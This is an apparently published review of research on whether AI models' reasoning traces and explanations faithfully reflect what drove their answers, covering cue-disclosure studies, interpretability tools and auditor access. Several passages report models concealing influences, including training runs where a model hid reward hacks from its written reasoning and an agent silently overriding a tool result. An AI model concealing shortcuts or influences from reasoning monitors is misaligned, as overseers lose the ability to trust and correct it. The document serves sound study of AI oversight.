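Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their cues included answers attributed to an authority and worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. According to Young, these cues systematically changed models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

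In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering. Their *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six kinds of cue: an expert's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, a visual pattern, metadata containing the answer, a grading program's code, and information obtained without authorisation. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the cues 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Traces that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so brevity doesn't seem to explain the omissions.

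Young used the same six categories on models released up to early 2026. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was almost no help in predicting the rate, and the kind of cue mattered more. The table gives two disclosure rates for the same traces, one from Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and one from a keyword search backed up by a panel of three other models. It leaves out the visual pattern, which caused only 186 switches.

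| Cue | Answers switched | Disclosed (Claude) | Disclosed (keywords and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata containing the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the grading program expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

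The two rates differ by 43 percentage points when the cue is the professor's opinion. The keyword search accepted any trace that mentioned the opinion, whereas Young asked Claude whether the trace relied on it to reach the answer. A trace that notes the professor's view, claims to work the problem out independently and arrives at C would probably pass the first test and fail the second. An auditor could still use such a trace to detect that the cue was present, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know why the model chose C.

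Differences like this make it risky to compare rates between papers. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 39 percent in Anthropic's study and 74.8 percent in Young's, but this doesn't show that models have become more likely to disclose cues. Young's cues were blunter, Claude may have applied a broader definition of disclosure, and the provider may have updated the model between the two studies.

Using keywords alone, Young found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5 percent of traces but only 28.6 percent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they recognised in their reasoning. That may be too strong, because the prompt asked only for one of four options, which gave the models little reason to mention a professor. A customer or auditor who sees only the final answer would still usually learn nothing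 about the cue.

### What reinforcement learning does to disclosure

Anthropic's researchers also tested whether more reinforcement learning would make models disclose more in their traces. According to Young, rewarding right answers raised disclosure modestly at first, then the improvement levelled off. When training instead taught models to exploit the cues for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. This is reward hacking, which means getting a reward through a shortcut the developer didn't intend. If the reward depends only on the answer, a model gains no reward by mentioning the shortcut.

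Training that puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run of this kind, separate from any production model. According to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent over the run, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was hacking less. But solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

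The fall in open discussion should be read with the second figure, because fewer mentions could mean either that the model took fewer shortcuts or that it disclosed fewer of them. If there were 1,000 hacks at the start and their number also grew by 26 percent, the undisclosed ones would have increased about fourfold, from 112 to 459, while the openly discussed ones would have fallen by only 10 percent, from 888 to 801. The 61 percent drop in hacking terms would then come mostly from the model using fewer such words in the traces that still discussed a hack. This calculation is rough because features associated with hacking are not a count of hacks.

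In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the model stopped mentioning it in the other run because of the training pressure on its reasoning, though we can't tell from two runs how large the effect would be elsewhere. An airline could have the same problem if it penalized every trace in which its agent considers skipping the confirmation. The agent might learn to skip the confirmation and write only about the 24-hour rule.

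### Cues that arrive through a tool

An agent gets much of its information from tools rather than from the user. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, with the same cue placed either in the user's message or in a tool result. The cues revealed a preference, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative, and the task invited the model to take a side, for example on a county's vote about resettling refugees.

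They counted a trace as disclosing the cue only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. They also measured how often a reader would face an undisclosed cue:

undisclosed rate = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − disclosure rate)

If 55 of 100 answers follow the cue and the traces for 33 of those answers disclose it, the disclosure rate is 60 percent (33 of 55) and the undisclosed rate is 22 percent (22 of 100). A model that rarely follows cues will have a low undisclosed rate even if its traces hardly ever disclose them.

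All 15 models disclosed the cue less often when it came from a tool, with drops ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The undisclosed rate was 3 to 21 points higher for tool results. Every model also disclosed less when it had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when it read a summary. The difficulty of interpreting raw material could explain some of this difference, but a gap of 13 to 14 points remained after adjusting for the models' own ratings of each text's clarity.

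The experiment provides weaker evidence that the cue changed the answer. Each task appears with both preferences, so a model that ignored the cue and always took one of the two sides would match it about half the time. Between 43 and 58 percent of answers matched the cue, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping only cases in which the model stayed uncommitted without a cue, but some of the remaining matches may still be coincidences. In those cases, a trace that doesn't mention tailoring is accurate. Coincidences would also make up a larger share of the matches wherever cues had less influence, which may explain part of the gap for tool results. Coincidence is less likely to explain why the two GPT-OSS models rarely disclosed the cues, because those models followed them often.

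Instructions didn't reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source, the gap in undisclosed rates narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models disclosed cues in the user's message less often. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

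Gema and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read each transcript and score how far the assistant had tailored its answer. It did this moderately well from the context and final answer alone. Adding the reasoning trace raised its AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02, to about 0.73, for cues in the user's message, and made no detectable difference for cues in tool results.

In these runs, the experimenters wrote the tool call, so the results concern how a model uses a tool's output, not why it chose the tool. Two other papers study that choice. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) finds that an agent can learn in training to associate a superficial feature of the prompt, such as a formatting tag, with a particular tool, and then call that tool when the task doesn't need it. The paper measures the effect as the difference in how often the agent calls the tool with and without the tag. The agents formed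 these associations only with tools they had already learned to use reliably.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether irrelevant memories about a user lead an agent to choose worse values for a tool call's arguments. It compares runs with no memories, neutral memories and biased memories, and counts an effect only if the biased memories shift the arguments significantly more than the neutral ones do. The neutral memories serve as a control, and adding an irrelevant sentence to Young's experiment would improve it in the same way.

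Both comparisons show that something in the context changed the agent's action. Calculating a disclosure rate would require reading the traces of the affected runs and counting how many mention the tag or the memory. For the airline, that would mean finding cases where a note such as "prefers quick service" makes the agent skip the confirmation, then checking what reason the agent gives.

### Using a heatmap to guide the explanation

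One possible remedy is to use a token attribution map to steer the written explanation. *Faithful Serum* (Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, 2026) studies explanations that a model writes after it has made a decision. It first tests them with counterfactuals, changing part of the input, such as the purchase time, and checking whether the decision responds as the explanation implies. It finds that the explanations often don't reflect the evidence behind the decision.

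Alon and colleagues' method needs no further training. It computes a heatmap of the tokens that contributed to the decision, then uses it to adjust the model's attention while the model writes the explanation, so that the text draws more on the high-scoring tokens. They report that this "significantly improves" faithfulness across several models, benchmarks and prompts. Their abstract doesn't quantify the improvement, and a statistically significant gain could still leave many explanations unfaithful.

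The method also depends on the heatmap. When a customer sends "Yes" and "Please go ahead", and either message would be enough, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. An explanation guided by that map might leave out the customer's consent, so the two would agree and mislead the reader in the same way. A counterfactual test offers some protection because it checks the explanation against the model's decisions, but a test that changes one message at a time would also miss the consent.

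*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* trains models to prefer explanations that agree with attribution scores for their decisions, and reports better agreement with no loss of task accuracy. Here too, agreement with the scores shows faithfulness only if the scores reliably identify what the decision depended on.

*FaithLM*, by Chuang, Wang and colleagues, avoids attribution scores and treats an explanation as faithful if contradicting its content shifts the model's prediction. This test is more direct, but an unfaithful explanation can still pass it. If an engineer adds "this ticket was not bought in the last 24 hours" to the airline agent's context, the agent may refuse to cancel because of that statement, even if the purchase time played no part in its original decision.

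### Omission and fabrication

A low disclosure rate doesn't show whether an explanation is incomplete or false. Suppose the airline's agent based its decision on both the purchase time and a note that the customer was a frequent flyer, but cites only the purchase time. Its explanation is true but incomplete. If the agent never used the purchase time, the same explanation is a fabrication and would lead the airline to check a rule that had no effect on the decision.

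Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that cue experiments mistake the first for the second. A network combines a great many influences in parallel, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. To test this, they sampled many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces discloses the cue. If n sampled answers follow the cue and c of their traces disclose it:

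faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. When the cue was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the cue was metadata or black squares marking the suggested answer, sampling more traces made hardly any difference.

The figure of 0.9 offers limited reassurance because an auditor usually has only the one trace that the agent wrote before it acted. If every trace had an independent 13.4 percent chance of disclosing the cue, at least one of 16 would disclose it 90 percent of the time, but any single trace would omit it about 87 percent of the time. The result does suggest that the model was able to mention the professor, but it doesn't establish that the rest of each trace was accurate.

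Their second test bears more directly on fabrication. They split the cue's effect on the probability p of the planted answer into two parts:

direct effect = p(cue, original trace) − p(no cue, original trace)

indirect effect = p(no cue, new trace) − p(no cue, original trace)

The model wrote the new trace with the cue in its prompt, but the trace doesn't mention the cue. Suppose p is 0.10 with the original trace and no cue. If adding the cue to the prompt raises p to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If instead the cue is left out and the new trace replaces the original, raising p to 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.25, and the new trace has carried some of the cue's influence.

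With the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, so the traces affected the answers and weren't only added afterward. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata, which states the answer outright, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares.

This is useful evidence that traces can affect answers, but a trace that affects an answer can still mislead people about where the answer came from. If the professor's opinion leads a model to write a bad argument for argon, and the argument then makes argon more probable, the trace is part of the cause. But a reader would blame a mistake in chemistry and not learn that the professor's opinion had prompted it. The original experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The 2026 conference version by Zaman and Srivastava adds reasoning models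 and reaches the same general conclusion.

### When the model needs the written steps

METR's reply to the cue experiments distinguishes tasks by whether the model needs to write out its reasoning. A model can use "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is no strong reason to expect the professor to appear in the trace. But if the model can't do a task without working through the steps in text, the trace contains at least part of the computation. A reader can learn from those steps even if the model never mentions where they came from.

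METR tested this on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, using mathematics problems that the models had failed in all of ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue that METR supplied. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a sentence and adding 4,002. For each clue, METR measured how often the model could find the answer if it had to reply immediately. If the model succeeded 1 percent of the time or less, METR counted the clue as requiring written reasoning.

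METR judged the traces by a strict standard, which requires the trace to acknowledge the clue, and a relaxed one, which only requires it to show every major step from the clue to the answer. In one of METR's examples, the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. The trace attributes the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 to a dream, then adds 7 to get 23. It passes the relaxed standard because it shows all the arithmetic, even though the dream is made up. A trace that attributes 23 to divine inspiration and shows no working fails both standards.

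METR found only three plausible failures of the relaxed standard in 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, and even those may have been labelling errors. Under the strict standard, the models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues. The result supports using a trace to see what calculation a model performed, but gives much less support for using it to find out where the inputs came from or why the model chose that answer.

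METR also tested whether another model could detect the use of a clue. It gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and o3 caught 99.3 percent of the runs that used one and correctly cleared 96.2 percent of those that didn't. The detection rate was still about 99 percent when the clue was so easy that the tested model didn't need to write anything to use it, because a trace with no real solution to a hard problem looks suspicious. A trace can therefore be useful to a monitor even when it is a false account of the model's reasoning.

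At these rates, most flags would be wrong if the behaviour were rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 376 runs that didn't, so only about one flag in five would be right. The test may also have been easier than detection in practice. Without special instructions, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85 percent of the time, so METR used an unnatural prompt that pushed the models to use them. The runs with and without clues also used different prompts and problems of different difficulty, which could have helped the detector.

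METR expects traces to be least reliable for simple behaviour, such as telling users what they want to hear. This fits what Gema and colleagues found, since agreeing with a preference takes no calculation and the traces added little to the information their monitor already had. Much of an airline agent's work is probably closer to these simple cases than to METR's harder clues. Checking whether a ticket bought at 9:10 this morning is less than 24 hours old takes one easy comparison, which a capable model may not need to write out. Calculating the refund on a partly used group booking, with different fares and fees for each passenger, is more likely to need written steps, so an auditor should learn more from the trace about how the agent reached the amount.

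The set of tasks that require written reasoning also changes as models improve. METR tested models from 2025, and newer ones may be able to solve some of the same clues without writing anything. METR acknowledges that models may eventually stop benefiting from written reasoning on such tasks, or that training may make the traces unreadable. Developers who rely on this argument would therefore have to repeat the no-writing test for each new model, on the tasks their agents perform.

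## Explanations compared with the network's internal mechanism

Changing the purchase time can show that the airline agent's decision depends on it without showing whether the agent subtracts times or only compares dates. Testing a late-evening purchase would distinguish these two methods, but other shortcuts might fail only on bookings that nobody thinks to test. Examining the network's internal computation can suggest which shortcuts to look for.

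### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching copies some of the network's activations from one run into another. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, illustrate it with the prompts "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". The experimenter runs the model on the Rome prompt and saves its activation at one layer and token. The model then runs on the Paris prompt with the saved activation in the same place. If the answer changes from France to Italy, that activation carried information about the city, and the rest of the network used it. In symbols:

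effect = d(M(x), M(x; h(x) ← h(x′)))

M is the model, x is the original prompt, x′ is the alternative, h is the activation at the chosen layer and token, and d measures the difference between the two outputs.

For the airline, the two runs could use the same conversation, with the ticket bought this morning in one and three days ago in the other. Patching different layers and tokens would show which of them carry information about the purchase to the tool call. It wouldn't directly show what that information is, since the activation might hold the ticket's age in hours or only whether it was bought today.

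Each patch also takes a forward pass. With 40 layers and a history of 10,000 tokens, patching each layer at each token separately would take 400,000 passes. Gradients can approximate the results with far less computation, but the engineer still has to work out what each important component does.

### Replacing neurons with features

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) dealt with this by building a more readable copy of part of the network. They applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, and to a small research model with 18 layers.

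A transformer's layers contain multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) as well as attention heads. The MLPs process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. Only a few of its units, called features, are active at a time. People label a feature by reading the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely. One feature might respond to the word "digital" and another to discussions of Texas.

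If x_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ, the features a_ℓ and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ_ℓ are:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

E and D are learned tables of weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. A feature can contribute to its own layer and every later one, which shortens the chains people must follow. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent.

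Substituting the features for the MLPs gives the replacement model. By itself it is a rough copy. For the 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which were ones the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence. To explain a particular output, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model for that prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention weights and the factors by which it rescales activations. Hold these fixed.
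2. At every layer and token, compute the difference between the MLP's real output and the reconstruction, and add it back as an error term.
3. Compute how much each active feature, error term and input token contributes to later features and to the output.
4. Remove the parts with little influence on the output, and group related features by hand.

After step 2, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, because the error terms supply whatever the features missed. The match therefore isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

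Fixing the attention weights makes step 3 simple. The contribution of source feature s to the input of target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection, added up over all the direct routes between them. Suppose a feature for "the sum ends in 5" receives 2 × 1.5 = 3.0 from one feature, −0.5 from another and 0.4 from error terms. Its input is 2.9, and if its threshold is 1, it is active. These contributions add up exactly, although only within the local replacement model.

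Error terms contribute to features, but no arrows in the graph lead into error terms, so the graph can't trace influence back past them. In one representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61 percent of the influence on the output could be traced back through features to the prompt, and the rest began in error terms. Another prompt disguised a request for malware with odd capitals and misspellings. The graph represented the disguised words almost entirely with error terms, so it couldn't show what had led Haiku to refuse.

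### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing features in that model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

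This is good evidence that Haiku represented Texas as an intermediate step toward its answer. A token map couldn't show that step, because "Texas" isn't in the prompt. The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was only part of the mechanism.

Broader tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graph's predictions of how strongly one feature affects another and the effects of removing features from the 18-layer model. When they made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. In the case studies, they usually chose the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect, which makes a successful result easier to get.

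Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. This is an informal estimate by the method's developers, who add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that other researchers can use to make these graphs for open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

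### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The clearest comparison between a written explanation and a mechanism comes from asking Haiku for 36 + 59. In the graph, one path estimates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. Another path computes the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

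The last-digit path needs an intermediate "6 + 9" feature because of how features work. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

A single feature that adds separate inputs from the two numbers can't detect every sum equal to 5 without also responding to some sums of 4 or 6. For example, the feature's inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. With the threshold at zero, the feature detects both sums of 5 only if both of their inputs are positive, but then the input for 1+3 or 2+4 must be positive too. The network avoids this error by first detecting particular pairs, much as a person remembers a table of one-digit sums.

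When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. They found that Haiku used the same features in this conversation as when it was given only the sum. They suggest that its reply doesn't match this mechanism because the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process that gave it no description of the method.

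The interventions support the two-path account, some more strongly than others. Suppressing the feature for a first number ending in 6 made Haiku answer 98, but this is also consistent with carrying, since 39 + 59 is 98 when a person carries the 1. The rough-size path provides stronger evidence. Suppressing either last digit shut down the last-digit path but left the feature for a sum near 92 mostly intact. If the model had needed a carry to work out the tens, losing the ones should have disrupted the tens too. Small transformers trained only on addition can learn to carry, so Haiku's explanation describes a possible method, but not the one found here. The explanation was also partly right, since Haiku did combine the 6 and the 9.

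A token map of the same sum would presumably give high scores to 36 and 59 and perhaps some credit to the plus sign. This would be accurate, and useful if the model had ignored one of the numbers. But the map would look much the same whether Haiku had carried the 1, used parallel paths or memorised the answer, because all three methods need both numbers. Changing 36 to 37 wouldn't distinguish the methods either, since each could give 96.

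The same "6 + 9" feature is also active in text that contains no arithmetic problem. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Haiku predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. Replacing it with a "9 + 9" feature changed the prediction to 1998. A token map might highlight the journal's name and volume number, but it would not show that the model had added anything.

### What the graphs leave out

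Holding attention fixed means a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter beside the correct option but didn't show how Haiku knew that 1945 was correct. An agent's tool calls copy a lot of information in this way. If the airline's customer had two bookings, a graph could trace K7Q2MD in the cancellation back to her message without explaining why the agent chose that booking.

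People also have to interpret the graph. Default pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth, but hundreds of nodes often remain. Even in the addition study, the researchers at first mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that represented any sum ending in 5. They found such mistakes by plotting the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but there is no complete set of inputs on which to check a feature labelled "customer consent".

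In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) turn the original network into a single linear graph instead of training a replacement. They do this by fixing the weights with which both attention and MLPs select information. From the graph they read the connections between components, the paths to the output and a score for each token. On GPT-2 small, an old and well-studied model, they recovered three connections that earlier researchers had established by patching. The expected components appeared in at least 95 percent of attempts.

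They then compared four methods on sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". The model should answer "Alice", and earlier work had shown that some attention heads use the second "Bob" to suppress that name. The table shows what share of all positive credit for predicting "Bob" each method assigned to the second "Bob".

| Method | Credit to the second "Bob" |
|---|---|
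| AttnLRP | 2.1% |
| Information Flow Routes | 4.8% |
| UNPACK (the linear graph) | 7.3% |
| CP-LRP | 26.2% |

In a separate test on 300 sentences, blanking high-scoring tokens first did more damage than blanking low-scoring ones first in 91 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the method. All four methods therefore passed a standard faithfulness test, even though they gave quite different amounts of credit to the same word. Chen, Plaat and van Stein write that "there is no ground truth for this comparison" and don't claim their method performed best. Patching can show that a component matters, but it doesn't determine what percentage of the credit a token should get.

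Their graph also attributed large contributions to components in the network's earliest layer on every prompt, whether or not a name was repeated. Only a comparison with matched prompts showed that these components weren't specific to the task. A large contribution is therefore not enough to show that a component caused the behaviour.

### Training a model to predict tests on itself

Building a graph for every action takes a lot of work, so some researchers train models to describe their computations directly. Li and colleagues ran interpretability tests on a model, then trained a copy of it to predict the results. In one task, the copy had to predict how activation patching would change the model's output on sentences like the one about Paris. In another, it received a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B" and had to predict whether and how the answer would change without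 the hint.

They included controls for guessing. The patching examples were split evenly between changed and unchanged answers, and the hint examples were split roughly evenly. They also trained a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same results. If general knowledge of how language models behave were enough, Llama should have predicted Qwen3-8B's results as well as Qwen did. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole result right.

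| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Patching | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The advantage over Llama suggests that Qwen's explanations used information about the model's own workings. But the patching result is less impressive than the rise from 5 percent implies, because an explainer that had access to the original answer and always predicted no change would be right about half the time.

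Li and colleagues call this advantage privileged access, but a model may also have it when explaining a similar model. In a third task, explainers described what individual features of Llama 3.1 8B respond to. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, and its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0. Qwen scored 70.3, while copying the description of the most similar feature in the training data scored 58.5. The advantage seems to come from similarity between the explainer's activations and those of the model it explains.

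The untrained Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6 percent of the time, which fits the cue experiments, where models often failed to disclose what had influenced them. Training clearly helped, but the tasks were narrow and had a fixed format. Nobody has shown that a model trained on "Hint: B" would correctly report the effect of a purchase time buried in a tool result. The hint task also concerns whether the answer depends on the hint, which an engineer could check by removing it. Li and colleagues say that people must always validate such self-descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

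### Translating activations into text

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), one identified the secret word "tree" from the activations of a model trained to hint at the word without saying it.

These oracles can seem to read a model's reasoning when they are only guessing it from the preceding text. An activation contains a lot of information about that text, so an oracle can reconstruct the text and answer from it. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this text inversion. To discourage it, they split a model's reasoning trace in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second part from activations in the first. A language model wrote the questions, which were meant to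 be hard to answer from the text of the first part alone.

Together with other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. The oracles still often gave made-up answers. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6 percent of the time. Keeping only the items where at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3 percent, but left 19.4 percent of the items.

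Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, need no questions. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a description, and another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for a close match, measured by the fraction of variance explained:

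FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one of their cases, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6, working as an agent, to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighing one for the tool's 92. Someone who saw only the reply would naturally have assumed that the answer came from the tool. Someone who also read the log would have seen the mismatch, but not the reason for it.

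The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text Claude had read. Statements are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than specific details, and when they recur over several tokens. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a training signal that curbs the growth of such errors in three families of open models. Researchers can check statements about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for statements about what the model was thinking.

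*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation, not that the description is correct. Suppose a verbaliser wrote "refund fraud" whenever the airline's agent processed a recent purchase. The reconstructor could learn which activation that phrase stood for and recover it perfectly, even though the description was wrong.

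Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, which reduced the fraction of variance explained (FVE) only slightly. This is evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but not against codes that depend on meaning, since a phrase such as "refund fraud" would survive translation. Their editing experiments are more convincing. In one, Claude had planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to be about a mouse, converted the edit into a change in the activations and applied it to Claude. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

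Even a true description of an activation may not explain the output. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim by whether it is true of the activation, and explicitly does not assess what the model computes next. The airline agent's activations could contain the exact purchase time even if only the date affected its decision.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs on both kinds of question with Qwen3-8B. To see whether the descriptions add anything to the text, they asked Qwen for facts such as the writer's native language, giving it either the text or NLA descriptions of its activations. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings they tried. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did better still from the text alone, so an auditor with access to such a model might not need the descriptions.

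In the test of influence, Qwen saw 30 questions with the correct options marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. If Qwen got the last question wrong, it answered again without the misleading mark, and a judge tried to predict from the NLA's description whether its answer would change. Giving the NLA more layers and earlier tokens improved results on most of the other evaluations but not on this one. Training it beyond the first 100 steps did not improve results on this one either.

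Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite another 2026 study by Karvonen and others, in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

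## What auditors receive and what they can check

Most methods for looking inside a network need its weights, which outside auditors rarely have. An auditor of the airline's agent might get only a log of messages and tool calls, or might also be able to rerun it on edited inputs. The level of access usually matters more than the choice of method, because it determines which claims the auditor can test.

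### What each kind of access allows

| What the auditor has | What it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Log of messages, tool calls and results | Checking the action against the policy, and the written explanation against the record | What the action depended on |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | Reading an outline of the stated reasons | Whatever the summary dropped or changed |
| Raw reasoning trace | Following written calculations and looking for disclosed cues | Influences the trace doesn't mention |
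| Probabilities of the tokens the model wrote | Token-based confidence scores | What would happen in a different context |
| Permission to rerun the agent on edited inputs | Counterfactual tests and confidence from repeated samples | How the network reached the action |
| Probabilities for text the auditor supplies | Leave-one-out, Shapley values and ContextCite | How the network reached the action |
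| Weights and activations | Gradients, AttnLRP, probes, patching and attribution graphs | What the internal components mean, which people still have to interpret |

The token probabilities a provider returns may not be enough for an auditor to compute an attribution map. Leave-one-out requires the probability of the original tool call in an altered context. Suppose the auditor deletes the customer's "yes" and the agent writes a reply instead of cancelling. If the provider reports probabilities only for the text the model generates, the auditor learns the probability of the reply but not of the cancellation. Some interfaces also list the most likely alternatives for each token, which helps if *cancel* is among them.

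An auditor with only a log can compute gradients on a proxy model, but these are more useful for finding relevant steps than for showing what the acting model depended on. Permission to rerun the agent helps more, because the auditor can create relevant cases instead of waiting for them to turn up.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have generally given ordinary customers summaries of a reasoning model's trace, not the raw text. Disclosure rates measured on raw traces don't carry over to these summaries. If the airline's agent writes "she's a frequent flyer, so be generous" in its raw trace and the summary includes only its check of the fare rules, an auditor who sees only the summary will wrongly conclude that the agent never mentioned her status.

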